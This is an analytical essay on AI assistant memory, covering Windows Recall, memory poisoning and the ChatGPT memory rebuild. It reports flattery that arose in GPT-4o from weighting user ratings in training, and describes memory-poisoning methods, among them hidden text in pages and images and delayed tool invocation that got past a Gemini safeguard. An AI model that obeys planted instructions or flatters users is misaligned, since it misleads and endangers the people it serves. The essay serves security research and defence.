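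Microsoft released Recall more widely in April 2025, about ten months after the original date. Users in the EU got it later that year. In *Responsible AI and trustworthy innovation on Windows* (2025), Microsoft again listed encryption, the identity check and the filter as safeguards.

### What outsiders found in the redesigned version

Shrishak called making Recall opt-in "an improvement" in the BBC's *Microsoft rolls out AI screenshot tool dubbed 'privacy nightmare'* (2025), but it did nothing for the people who write to a Recall user. If Nora sends a friend a disappearing message and the friend has Recall on, a copy can stay on the friend's PC. Nora has not agreed to that and has no way of knowing. In May 2025, the messaging app Signal, which offers disappearing messages, blocked Recall from capturing its window (Schneier, *Signal Blocks Windows Recall*, 2025).

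The ICO told the BBC that it was still in contact with Microsoft, and that it expected the company to be more open with users and not to use the data for new purposes. It said that it "does not grant prior approval for any products or services". Its questions in 2024 may have added to the pressure on Microsoft, but the release did not depend on the answers.

The information security office at the University of Pennsylvania warned in April 2025 that Recall had "substantial and unacceptable" problems with security, legality and privacy, and strongly urged the university's administrators to disable it.

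The technology site The Register tested the filter that August, according to The BL:UF's *Microsoft Rebuilt Windows Recall After a Security Disaster* (2026). Recall left out card details typed into Microsoft's own shop, as well as a bank's account and routing numbers, but it saved pages showing the account balance and deposits. The filter did what Microsoft had promised, because balances were never on the company's list, but most people would call a bank balance sensitive. The filter would have scored well on a test based only on that list.

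The most serious dispute began on 6 March 2026, when Hagenah reported a new weakness to Microsoft. Hagenah considered the encryption sound and the enclave "rock solid", but Recall passed the decrypted data to the program that displays the timeline, which has much weaker protection. Once a user had unlocked Recall, malware running under that user's account could collect the data from that program. Beaumont confirmed the finding and saw no alerts from security software.

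Microsoft closed the case on 3 April. iTnews reported in *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability* that the company considered the behaviour to be within Recall's "current, documented security design". Some commentators agreed. Thurrott argues in *Microsoft Denies a New Recall Security Vulnerability Claim* that Recall protects data exactly as Microsoft has always claimed, and that someone who has signed in to Windows can always run a harmful program.

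Microsoft's September 2024 description of the design supports each side in part. The company disclosed that the display program was outside the enclave and "untrusted". It also wrote that the design "restricts attempts by latent malware" to steal data after the user signs in. Microsoft did not claim to prevent such theft, but a reader could easily have concluded that Recall was now safe from the kind of attack Beaumont had shown in 2024. Malware on a Windows PC can usually read the user's documents anyway, but Recall makes the theft worse because it can hold months of material that the user never decided to keep.

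Microsoft didn't publish the results of its penetration tests, so outsiders can't tell whether the testers missed this weakness or found it and accepted it. Hagenah also reported that it was possible to extract screenshots and read some details about them without passing the identity check, which is harder to defend as part of the design.

The number of people at risk is limited for now, because fewer than 10% of Windows 11 PCs could run Recall in April 2026, according to GeekWire's *One year after its rocky launch, Microsoft’s Windows Recall still raises security red flags* (2026), and it keeps a record only if the owner has turned it on. Microsoft is also testing a more modest app, which Huculak (2026) describes in *Microsoft’s Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs*. It saves only what the user selects and doesn't record the screen automatically, much like a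 chatbot that saves a memory only when the user asks. Such an app would hold much less for a thief to take, but it couldn't find a dress the user saw last week unless the user had saved it.

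## Web pages and files that plant false memories

Recall's critics worried that outsiders could read a user's record. With a chatbot's memory, outsiders can also add to the record without breaking into anything.

A language model receives the user's request and any web page or file it is reading as one run of text, and it can't reliably tell which parts are instructions from the user. If the page or file contains an instruction, the model may follow it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Without memory, the damage usually ends with the chat. In an attack called memory poisoning, the instruction can cause an assistant that writes to memory to save a false claim as a fact about the user, which can then affect later chats.

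Suppose Nora asks her assistant to summarise an article about running shoes, and hidden text in the article causes the assistant to save a memory that she prefers a certain brand. Months later she asks which shoes to buy for her half-marathon. The assistant recommends that brand, and nothing in the new chat shows that the recommendation came from the article.

A false memory can do more harm when the assistant can act. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an e-mail that tricks an assistant into forwarding invoices to a stranger. An assistant without memory may leak one invoice, but one with memory may save the forwarding as the user's preference and forward every later invoice too.

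### ChatGPT in 2024

In May 2024, within weeks of OpenAI giving memory to paying subscribers, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that outside content could change what ChatGPT remembered. Rehberger's post *ChatGPT*, on the blog Embrace The Red, describes three routes: a document in a connected Google Drive, an uploaded image and a web page. The web page was the hardest to exploit, apparently because OpenAI had added some protection to browsing, but Rehberger got past it a few times. Outside text could add dozens of false memories at once or delete all the real ones. ChatGPT still showed its "Memory updated" notice, which was the user's main chance of catching the change.

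OpenAI closed the report as a "Model Safety Issue" and did not count it as a security vulnerability. In June, Rehberger sent a more serious version. According to Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, a planted memory could make ChatGPT's Mac app send an attacker everything the user typed and every answer in all later chats. The attack relied on an older leak that Rehberger had reported in April 2023, which OpenAI had partly fixed, and only in the web version.

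OpenAI fixed the Mac app in September 2024, which stopped the data leak, but web pages and documents could still write memories. OpenAI had known about this problem for almost four months when it opened memory to free users.

The security company Tenable contacted OpenAI about a related weakness that December. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* describes harmful text in the comments under a popular article, which could alter the memories ChatGPT keeps for anyone who asks it to summarise the article. OpenAI had not deployed a fix when Tenable published its advisory.

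### Gemini in 2025

Google had a better safeguard. Gemini generally doesn't use sensitive tools, including memory, while it is processing outside content. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* (2025) shows how a document could get around this by having its instructions take effect only after the user's next reply. Gemini then treated the save as the user's own request. It recorded that Rehberger was 102 years old and thought the earth was flat.

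Rehberger had reported this in December 2024, more than a year after reporting the underlying trick. Google classified it as an abuse-related risk with low likelihood and low impact, and said the product team might still fix it. The post does not mention a fix.

Rating the likelihood as low is defensible, since the user has to open a malicious document and then keep chatting. But people often open documents from strangers, and the effect on one person can last. Nassi, Cohen and Yair demonstrated 14 attacks on Gemini assistants using e-mails, calendar invitations and shared documents, and listed permanent memory poisoning as one of five classes of threat.

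### Claude Opus 4.7 and the limits of ten runs

In April 2026 Rehberger asked Claude Opus 4.7 to analyse an image with text hidden in it. Embrace The Red's *Breaking Opus 4.7 with ChatGPT (Hacking Claude's Memory)* reports that Claude stored false facts in 5 of 10 runs, including that the user was a 43-year-old NASA astronaut named Neo. In every run, including those five, Claude either flagged a possible attack or questioned whether it should save such facts. The software could have protected the user by blocking all saves once the model raised an alarm.

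Rehberger had filed a report with Anthropic in March, apparently based on an earlier demonstration with Opus 4.6. Anthropic closed it as a safety issue and suggested a separate address for model problems. Rehberger sent the research there and never heard back. This post records no fix either.

Five out of ten sounds like a rate of 50%, but ten runs establish very little. The usual way to show this is a 95% interval. Its lower end is the true rate *p* at which five or more successes in ten runs would happen only 2.5% of the time:

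Σₖ₌₅¹⁰ C(10, *k*) *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.025

This gives a lower end of about 19%. The same calculation for five or fewer successes gives an upper end of about 81%, so the image might work anywhere from one time in five to four times in five. Even though the suspicion appeared in all ten runs, its true rate could be as low as 69%. With 50 successes in 100 runs, the interval would shrink to 40–60%.

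The interval accounts only for chance variation between runs. All ten runs used one image, one request and an account with no history, so they are weak evidence about other images or about accounts that people have used for years. Even a 19% failure rate would be serious, because someone who puts a harmful image on a popular page doesn't need it to work on every visitor.

### "Summarize with AI" buttons

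These were all demonstrations by researchers. Microsoft (2026) reported on 10 February that ordinary companies were trying something similar as a form of advertising. Its security researchers reviewed links in e-mail over 60 days and found 50 different attempts by 31 companies in fields such as health, finance and law. The companies hid these attempts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons and similar links. A click opened the user's assistant with a request already filled in, which asked for a summary and told the assistant to remember the company as, for example, a trusted source. One of the companies sold security products. Free tools for making such buttons were available online.

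Microsoft counted attempts and said their effect varied between assistants and over time. It gave no success rate, so it's unclear how many people ended up with a planted recommendation.

Microsoft treated the practice as a security threat. It said its Copilot assistant blocks known attack patterns and separates the user's instructions from outside content. Microsoft also said that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. That separation may not help much against these buttons, because they put the request in the box where the user types.

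### How newer models fare

In the largest test of commercial models, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (*Hidden in Memory*, May 2026) placed harmful text in ordinary documents such as news articles, legal filings and code, then checked whether the model saved the intended false memory. Some of these memories were about the user's preferences or beliefs, and others were meant to change how the assistant used its tools.

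| Model | Saved a false preference or belief | Saved a false memory aimed at its actions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% |

The first column is based on 500 trials per model, so the margin of error for Claude is only about four percentage points. These results reflect a determined attacker, because the researchers had one model repeatedly rewrite the attack while another criticised it. A cruder attack, a fake user review, never worked on Claude and almost never worked on the GPT models, but it fooled Gemini in 62% of the trials on preferences and beliefs.

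Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks on the live websites of ChatGPT and Claude, and 24 worked on each. They had chosen attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory, so the 96% success rate shows that laboratory results carry over to real products but doesn't estimate how often attacks would work in general.

A planted memory mostly affects chats on related topics. When a later question was related to the false memory, the system retrieved that memory at least 90% of the time. Once retrieved, the memory changed 42–85% of related conversations and 60–89% of related tasks that used tools. On unrelated topics, it changed at most 6% of conversations and 17% of tasks. Nora's false shoe preference would probably affect her shoe shopping but not her dinner suggestions.

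Yang and colleagues published the newest benchmark in November 2026. They planted one harmful text early in a long series of office, travel and banking tasks and tracked its effects through later sessions. With GPT-5.6-Luna, the attack succeeded in at least one later session in 15–46% of runs, depending on which of five open-source memory systems they used. Texts tailored to each system raised the range to 30–71%.

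Existing memories gave some protection. When the researchers first loaded about 50 harmless conversations, four of the five systems still saved the planted text almost every time, but it was then only one of many memories they could retrieve. It affected fewer later tasks in every system, and none in one called Letta. In another, Memora, it still had an effect at some point in 45% of runs. A company that tests for poisoning only on empty accounts could therefore overestimate the danger, although empty accounts hide the danger of most memory faults.

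No published test of memory poisoning seems to cover GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4. Rehberger found recent Claude models much harder to attack than older ones, so the newest models may resist attacks better. But GPT-5.5 saved false preferences as readily as GPT-5.4 did.

### A security defect or a model problem?

OpenAI and Anthropic filed Rehberger's reports under safety, and Google filed the one it received under abuse. Rehberger's posts don't give the companies' full reasoning, but there is a reasonable case for these categories. The memory tool correctly carried out the model's commands, and nobody got past a password. The model misjudged whose instruction it was following, and it does so only in some runs. Engineers can't patch that like an ordinary bug, so the natural remedy is more training.

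Rehberger replied that letting untrusted content add to or wipe a user's memories is a security vulnerability and "has nothing to do with 'model safety'". Tenable also insisted to OpenAI that it was reporting a security issue. Microsoft's report cites an entry for memory poisoning in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

The label affects who has to fix the problem. Training the model differently can make the mistake rarer, but the people who build the product can make some versions of it impossible, because every save passes through ordinary software that can block it.

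An experiment by Pulipaka and colleagues suggests that product teams and the people who train the models both have work to do. GPT-5.5 saved false memories far less often when the researchers presented documents and the memory tool to it the way Claude's or Gemini's software does, which is a matter of product design. Claude kept resisting false memories meant to influence its actions even in a more permissive setup, probably because of its training. Better training takes time and isn't certain to bring the rate to zero, so product teams shouldn't wait for it.

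Companies have since begun to accept some reports of this kind. In March 2026, OpenAI began paying for reports of safety problems that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). These include attacks in which outside text makes an agent, such as OpenAI's browser, do something harmful or leak data, if the attack works at least 50% of the time. It isn't clear whether a false memory planted in an ordinary chat would count. Google's programme covers "persistent manipulation of a victim's AI environment" but excludes content-related prompt injections, according to Briefly's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. A planted memory could arguably fall into either category.

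OpenAI's 50% threshold is a poor fit for memory. A web page that poisoned the memory of one reader in ten would fall far below it, but with 10,000 readers the page would affect about a thousand people. Ten runs are also too few to show whether an attack meets the threshold, because an attack that works half the time has about a 38% chance of succeeding in fewer than five of them.

### Defences and what they cost

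The simplest defence is to tell the model to be careful. Pulipaka and colleagues used an automatic method to write better warnings, which cut the rate at which GPT-5.5 saved false preferences from 99.8% to 1.2%. When they adapted the attack to the warnings, the rate rose to 15.2% for GPT-5.5 and from 6.2% to 64.6% for Kimi K2.6. The models still saved things when users directly asked them to, but direct requests accounted for only about 4% of the entries in the audit of ChatGPT's saved memories. The warnings could therefore stop models from saving useful things that users didn't directly ask them to save, and this check would miss that.

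Filters have a similar hidden drawback, because they can remove harmless memories. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) tested several on harmless conversations, using a small Gemini model. One filter had the model judge each memory as the system retrieved it. This filter dropped 2.2% of the retrieved memories, so 14.9% of questions lost at least one, and a blind check found no good reason for 48 of 50 sampled removals. It also increased the text the model had to process by 3%. Accuracy didn't measurably change, though the test could have missed a loss of up to 2.6 percentage points.

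Anthropic tells Claude never to store "verbatim commands" in memory, according to the memory tool instructions that Embrace The Red reproduces. Rehberger found lasting instructions harder to plant in Claude than facts. The ban can interfere with harmless standing requests, such as always answering formally. It also doesn't stop false facts, like the ones in the astronaut test, and a planted recommendation works just as well when it is worded as a fact about which source the user trusts.

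Asking the user before saving would catch many false facts, if the user reads the question. Rehberger recommends this for Gemini, and for ChatGPT when untrusted content is in the chat. Claude's instructions require the model to check with the user before removing or replacing an entry, but not before adding one. The interruptions needn't be a great burden, since the 65 people with entries in the ChatGPT audit had about 32 each over a period of up to two years. The question should appear as a button outside the conversation, because the Gemini attack worked by misusing an ordinary reply. Confirmation is harder to add to chat-history memory, which rewrites a whole profile in the background. The company would have to show users a list of proposed changes, and many people would probably approve it unread.

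Another defence is to record where each memory came from. *SMSR* (2026) offers a proof that this record has to be made when the memory is written. If a filter checks only a memory's wording when the system retrieves it, an attacker with unlimited attempts can always find wording that gets through. Keeping the record has little downside, but acting on it can exclude useful information. A system that treats all file content as untrusted will also treat as untrusted the uploaded lab results that helped ChatGPT suggest an extra vaccination to an OpenAI executive. Bhowmik's source check showed no downside, but only because the test counted every message as the user's own.

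The system also has to keep this record when it summarises a session. One scheme that *MemPoison* (2026) tested gives tool results a weight of 0.4 and summaries of past sessions a weight of 0.9, so a false claim from a web page could gain credibility once the system had summarised it. A memory can be wrong even when its source is correct. *Is it my preference?* (2026) describes an attack in which a post truthfully states one person's preference and another person's assistant saves it as its own user's preference. Neither a source check nor a search for false content catches the error, because the source is accurate and the post is true.

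The strictest rule is to block all saving once a chat contains outside content. Rehberger suggested something close to this in 2024, after finding that ChatGPT's browsing had no such block. OpenAI has since adopted a version of it for the agent mode of its browser, which cannot read or write ChatGPT memories, according to a help page that Willison quotes. But under the strict rule, if a user opens an article and then mentions that she has moved, the assistant can't save her new address until she repeats it in another chat. The rule would affect more chats as assistants read mail and files more often.

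The block has to last for the rest of the chat. Otherwise, an attack can take effect when the user sends the next message, as one did with Gemini. The block must also cover any separate program that writes memories after the conversation. When Pulipaka and colleagues used such a program, it still saved the false preferences in 75% of trials with GPT-5.5, so a company would have to keep the text of web pages and files out of the program's input.

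## ChatGPT's automatic memory: the 2025 launch, the GPT-4o rollback and the 2026 rebuild

Since 10 April 2025, when OpenAI introduced chat-history memory, a background program has written memories for ChatGPT. Before then, ChatGPT carried over only saved memories, which users could open and delete individually. With the new feature, it also drew on everything a paying customer had ever discussed with it, using a profile the customer couldn't open.

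OpenAI gave the launch little publicity at the time. It added a few sentences to the top of its February 2024 post about memory and posted a tweet, which Willison thought was the closest thing to an official announcement. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, a dated list of product changes, have an entry for 10 April about retiring an older model, GPT-4, but nothing that day about memory.

The added sentences explained what the feature did and how to turn it off, but mentioned no tests. The same page also included, further down, the 2024 statement that OpenAI was steering ChatGPT away from proactively remembering health details. OpenAI didn't say whether this covered the new memory, which consisted entirely of things ChatGPT picked up without being asked. If Nora had mentioned her epilepsy in 2023, before ChatGPT had any memory, she couldn't have told from the announcement whether it was now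 in her profile.

Plus and Pro subscribers got the feature first. Those in Europe got it on 8 May and had to turn it on themselves. On 3 June, free users began to get a lighter version that covers recent conversations. Outside Europe, anyone who had memory on received the upgrade automatically. Many of these people had agreed to let ChatGPT keep a list of notes, or had never turned memory off, and they now had a profile as well. The upgrade did not affect people who had turned memory off.

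The rollout was staged only loosely. It began with subscribers, who probably have the longest histories and therefore the fullest profiles, so they are not an obviously low-risk group to start with. Six days after the launch, OpenAI also let ChatGPT use memories when searching the web through outside search companies, so a remembered detail could end up in a query to one of them.

### Willison's objection to the hidden profile

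Willison worried more about control than privacy. Serious users of language models put a lot of effort into choosing the model's input. They could delete any saved memory they didn't want, but the profile removed that control. Willison didn't want his "fondness for dogs wearing pelican costumes" to affect real work.

It also spoiled an experiment in which Willison was testing whether o3, another OpenAI model, could work out where a photograph was taken. He had to start again when he realised that ChatGPT already had the name of his town from earlier chats. Anyone who tests ChatGPT from a personal account has the same problem, because two people can ask the same question and get different answers for reasons neither can see.

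OpenAI had told users that they could ask ChatGPT what it remembered, but Willison got the full profile only with a prompt that another user had shared. The prompt listed the profile's section headings and asked for the text under each one, which hardly anyone would think to do. When he asked ChatGPT how to opt out, it couldn't tell him. He eventually found that he could turn the whole feature off or archive individual chats to keep them out of the profile.

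He had worried that one silly conversation might have an outsized effect on later ones, but he found that the profile was a sensible summary. He wanted memory that stayed inside a project, and OpenAI released that on 22 August 2025. With project-only memory, ChatGPT uses other chats from the same project but nothing from outside it, and it carries nothing from the project into other chats. If Nora had a project for her running, ChatGPT could take her epilepsy into account in every training plan without bringing it into her work e-mails, but she would have to set up the project before mentioning her epilepsy.

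### Five days in April

Two weeks after the memory launch, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's main model. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. The model had become sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. GPT-4o later featured in lawsuits over harm to users, and OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

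In its post-mortem of 2 May, OpenAI traced the problem to training. After a model has learned from examples of good answers, OpenAI has it write many replies, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. The signals cover qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings people give in ChatGPT.

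OpenAI hasn't published the formula, but a weighted sum shows how adding a reward signal can do harm. Suppose the total reward is *R* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂, where *r*₁ is the main signal, *r*₂ is the user rating and the weights add up to 1. An honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 with users, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If only the main signal counts, the honest reply wins by 0.8 to 0.6. If user ratings have a weight of 0.3, the flattering reply wins by 0.69 to 0.68. The numbers are invented, but OpenAI gave essentially this explanation, saying that the changes in the update together weakened the signal that had been holding sycophancy in check.

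OpenAI also said that each change had looked beneficial by itself. The changes may have caused the trouble only when combined, in which case testing them one at a time wouldn't have been enough.

### What each stage of the review found

The post-mortem is unusually frank about what happened at each stage.

| Stage | What it covered | Could it stop a launch? | Result in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
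| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Apparently not by itself | Generally good |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model feels to use | Only if managers acted on it | Some testers felt the behaviour was slightly off |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Yes | No failure reported |
| Tests of hallucination and deception | False statements and misleading behaviour | Rarely, since OpenAI used them more to track progress | Not reported |
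| Severe-risk tests and red teams | Cyberattacks, biological weapons and other known harms, for the most advanced models or risky new products | Probably | Not reported |
| A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences, patterns of use | It informed the decision | Users seemed to like the model |

No stage of the launch process tested specifically for sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines for model behaviour, the Model Spec, already discouraged it. The company had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while" and had research under way on related subjects such as emotional reliance, but none of that work had become part of the process.

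The tests that could block a launch mostly checked whether a malicious person could use the model to do harm. Such tests had little chance of catching the problem in April, when the user was usually an ordinary person and the harm came from the model agreeing with them.

The expert testers came closest to identifying the sycophancy. None of them explicitly flagged it, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style, but some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had to weigh those testers' unease against good test results. It launched the update because users in the trial had responded well, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

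That decision is easier to criticize in hindsight. Testers who feel that a model is a bit off can't always explain why, and a company that stopped every release over a vague complaint would release very little. But the user ratings were weaker evidence than they looked, because OpenAI had both trained and tested the model partly on thumbs-up ratings. If the training had taught the model to please people at the expense of accuracy, the trial would still have shown good ratings. The testers' opinions were worth more here because they didn't come from the same source as the training signal.

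### What memory had to do with it

The memory launch and the model update were separate changes, though they came only two weeks apart. The launch on 10 April gave the model more information about the user, while the update on 24 and 25 April changed the model itself.

The update did include changes to memory. In the release notes for 25 April, OpenAI said it was "optimizing when it saves memories", alongside better problem-solving and "subtle changes" to the way the model responds. In its post-mortem, OpenAI listed memory among the areas the update was meant to improve, along with user feedback and fresher data. It didn't say how much each contributed.

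OpenAI reported its finding about memory in a single sentence. It wrote that "in some cases, user memory contributes to exacerbating the effects of sycophancy", but that it had no evidence that memory "broadly increases it".

OpenAI's next steps fit the view that the model was the main cause. It withdrew the model but kept chat-history memory, which it extended to Europe ten days after the rollback began and to free users less than a month after that. With the old model back and memory still on, OpenAI described the responses as "more balanced". So memory alone doesn't seem to have been enough to produce behaviour as bad as in April, though it could still have made a bad model worse.

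To find out, OpenAI would have had to test both models with memory on and with memory off. If *S* is the share of sycophantic replies, the extra effect of memory under the new model is

(*S*[new, on] − *S*[new, off]) − (*S*[old, on] − *S*[old, off]).

Suppose memory raises the share from 10% to 12% with the old model and from 20% to 30% with the new one. Memory's extra effect with the new model is then 10 − 2 = 8 percentage points, and a test on blank accounts would miss all of it. OpenAI published no figures of this kind. Comparing free users, who didn't have chat-history memory in April, with paying users would have been an easy but poor substitute, because the two groups ask for different things.

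The second half of OpenAI's sentence, that it had no evidence of a broad increase, also doesn't show that it had looked carefully, because OpenAI didn't say how it had looked. An average can hide a serious problem for a minority. If memory raised the rate of sycophantic replies by 20 percentage points for one user in ten and changed nothing for everyone else, the overall rate would rise by only two points. With a true rate of around 20%, a comparison of 500 replies with memory and 500 without would probably miss that change, because its standard error would be about 2.5 points. The affected users could well be the people who confide in ChatGPT most, since they give it the most personal material to agree with. Later experiments have measured the effect of memory on sycophancy directly.

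### The promised changes

OpenAI committed itself to several changes after the rollback:

- It would treat problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was an indirect measure or a tester's judgement and the A/B results looked good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy to the launch process.
- It would give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision.
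- In some cases it would add an "alpha" phase, in which users who opted in could try a model and comment before launch.
- It would improve its automated tests and A/B experiments.
- It would check more thoroughly that models follow the Model Spec.
- It would announce even subtle updates, and explain their known limitations.

The first promise is the most important, because it would have changed the outcome in April. It's also the hardest for outsiders to check, since they normally wouldn't hear about a launch that OpenAI blocked.

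Some evidence suggests that OpenAI followed through for its models. When it made GPT-5's personality warmer in August 2025, OpenAI said in the release notes that internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy over the previous personality. It had made no such statement in April. OpenAI also listed known limitations when it updated voice and search in June 2025. For voice mode, these included rare bursts of gibberish or what sounded like adverts.

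None of the promises mentions memory, even though OpenAI said in the same post that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse. OpenAI didn't say whether the new sycophancy tests would run with memory on, and it didn't specify this in its August note about GPT-5 either.

### From notes to a continuously revised profile

Over the following year, OpenAI automated more of ChatGPT's memory management. In October 2025, ChatGPT began ranking saved memories by how recent they were and how often the user talked about the subject, and moving less important ones to the background. Users could turn the ranking off, promote a particular memory or restore an earlier version. From January 2026, paying users could see which past chats ChatGPT had used in an answer. In May, OpenAI added a broader view of sources that also includes saved memories and custom instructions.

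The full rebuild followed on 4 June 2026. OpenAI had used a first version of "dreaming", its name for the background process, since April 2025, but only to supplement the saved notes. The new version, which Thurrott's *OpenAI is Improving How ChatGPT's Memory Works* identifies as Dreaming V3, can work without them. People who prefer the list of saved notes can switch back to it in the settings.

OpenAI's main reason for the change was that saved notes go out of date. A user who tells ChatGPT they are in Singapore may still get Singapore restaurants after flying home. In OpenAI's demonstration, a user asks for takeaway that is still open and gets a list of places in Singapore, where it is 5:19 on a Sunday morning. Saved notes could also contradict each other, and users had to sort them out themselves.

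The new system revises what it has stored, so "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. This is an improvement, but it can also introduce a new kind of error. If the user cancels the trip and never mentions it, a system that goes by the date will record a trip that never happened. A good test of revision would therefore include plans that fell through.

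The opposite error is to drop something that is still true. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Dreaming V3 Sacrifices Real Personalization for Compute Savings*, a user complained that the system might treat a fact as stale and change or remove it without notice, and that users couldn't pin a memory permanently. This is one person's complaint about what could happen, and going back to the old list partly addresses it. But the concern is reasonable, because a system that updates memories has to distinguish temporary facts, such as being in Singapore, from facts that usually last, such as having epilepsy.

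Users can see much more than they could in 2025. They can type a correction into the memory summary, or highlight a passage and change it. On 12 June, OpenAI added a control that deletes the memories shown in the summary and turns memory off. It does not delete old chats, so ChatGPT may create new memories from them if the user turns memory on again.

### A cheaper system for free users

OpenAI said that recent improvements had cut the computing needed to provide dreaming to free users to about a fifth of what it had been. This made it practical to offer them the new system, starting over the following weeks. OpenAI also doubled the memory capacity of paying users. The amount of computing matters a good deal in this design because a background process has to keep rereading the conversations of hundreds of millions of people, whereas a notes tool runs only when there is something to write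 down.

OpenAI's new system scored better on average than its predecessors in the company's tests, which is evidence against what the forum complaint's title suggests, that OpenAI gave up quality to save money. The scores don't show whether quality fell for people with long, carefully maintained lists of notes, who may have different needs from the users in those tests.

In February 2026, OpenAI began testing ads on its free and cheapest paid plans in the United States. If a user has ad personalization on, OpenAI can use past chats and memories to choose which ads to show. OpenAI says that advertisers never see chats or personal details, and that during the test no ads appeared in chats about health or politics. That rule covers only the chat where the ad appears. OpenAI doesn't say in its note whether a health detail in memory can influence an ad in a chat about something else, such as Nora's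 search for running shoes. OpenAI didn't give advertising as a reason for the rebuild, but the rebuild means it will have fuller memories to draw on for many of the people who see ads.

### What the three scores measure

OpenAI tested the 2026 system on the three abilities that it thinks make a good memory.

To measure recall, testers ask ChatGPT a question that depends on a fact from an earlier chat. In the published example, a user asks what they need to buy for "my underwater photography setup". With memory, ChatGPT names the user's camera, housing and lights and picks out a compatible part, instead of giving a general shopping list. The scores were 41.5% for the saved memories of 2024, 67.9% for the combination of notes and early dreaming in 2025, and 82.8% for the new system.

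The second measure is whether ChatGPT follows preferences and constraints, for instance by suggesting vegetarian meals to a vegetarian. The score rose from 55.3% with an earlier system to 71.3% with the new one. The third measure uses questions where the right answer depends on how much time has passed, and the score rose from 52.2% to 75.1%. The new system still got about one in four time questions wrong and failed slightly more often on preferences.

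Chance is unlikely to explain gains this large unless the tests were very small. With only 100 questions per system, the rise in recall between 2025 and 2026 would be about two and a half times its standard error. But in its announcement, OpenAI doesn't say how many questions it used, how it chose them, or whether the same language model answered them for all three systems. If each memory system ran with the language model current at the time, some of the improvement came from better models.

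All three scores measure usefulness. They don't show whether ChatGPT keeps Nora's epilepsy out of a cover letter. For that, OpenAI would have to publish how often ChatGPT brings up a fact when it's irrelevant or unwelcome.

The preference measure could catch a little of this. One of OpenAI's example preferences is an instruction not to bring up someone called Stan again, and a system that kept mentioning Stan would presumably fail. But the measure covers only things the user has already asked ChatGPT not to mention, usually after ChatGPT has brought them up at least once.

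OpenAI also describes the recall test ambiguously. It says that the model is "rewarded" when it uses the relevant context correctly, which may just mean that the model gets a point. If OpenAI also used the test as a reward in training, the scores would have the same weakness as the user ratings of April 2025, because training would have pushed the model towards what the test measures. Such training could also have taught the model to use memory more readily without teaching it when not to use it.

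### Did the 2025 promises show in 2026?

OpenAI clearly kept its promise to communicate better. In April 2025, users got a tweet and a few lines added to the top of an old post. In June 2026, they got a long explanation with worked examples, an entry in the release notes and a notice inside ChatGPT when the new system reached their account.

OpenAI was less thorough about limitations. Its announcement describes the old system's faults at length but lists none for the new one. A month earlier, OpenAI had warned in its release notes that the list of sources under an answer may be incomplete, which is the sort of information it had promised to provide.

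The promise about sycophancy is more important, and the launch was disappointing in that respect. *Dreaming* reports no safety tests, whether for sycophancy, sensitive facts or planted memories. OpenAI may well have run such tests without including them in a product announcement. But it gave recall scores to a tenth of a percentage point, and it had known for more than a year that memory could make sycophancy worse. If the results were good, OpenAI could easily have added a sentence like the one about GPT-5 in August 2025.

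OpenAI's 2025 promises were about new models, while the rebuild changed what goes into the model's input. An engineer could reasonably treat those as different kinds of release with different reviews. But OpenAI itself had concluded in 2025 that "There's no such thing as a 'small' launch," and the distinction hardly matters to users, since either change can alter every answer they get.

OpenAI could test this mostly by running its existing sycophancy tests with and without a profile that dreaming has written.

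OpenAI took more care with ChatGPT's Health feature, which lets users connect their medical records. In January 2026 it opened Health to a small group of early users, with a waiting list for others, and kept Health conversations and memory separate from the rest of ChatGPT. The wider US release in July drew on those users' feedback. This process was close to the opt-in phase OpenAI had promised for some launches. OpenAI didn't mention such a phase for the memory rebuild.

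Since September, ChatGPT by default no longer asks each time before using relevant, newly connected health data, though it still asks before sensitive actions such as e-mailing a training plan to a running partner. OpenAI's reason was that more than 70% of Health users had already chosen this. Fewer than 30% had not, and new users who want to be asked each time now have to find the setting.

### Temporary chats that can read memory

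Temporary chats, which neither used existing memories nor created new ones, were long the simplest way to keep something out of ChatGPT's memory. On 27 August 2026, OpenAI added options that let users allow either in a temporary chat.

A user can now start a personalized temporary chat, which reads memories, custom instructions and connected apps but adds nothing to memory. The user has to choose this at the start of the chat and can't change it later. The default is still a temporary chat without personalization. The new option suits someone who wants advice that takes their circumstances into account but doesn't want a record of the question. But because a temporary chat may now be personalized, someone like Willison, who needs answers free of his own history, has to check which kind he has opened.

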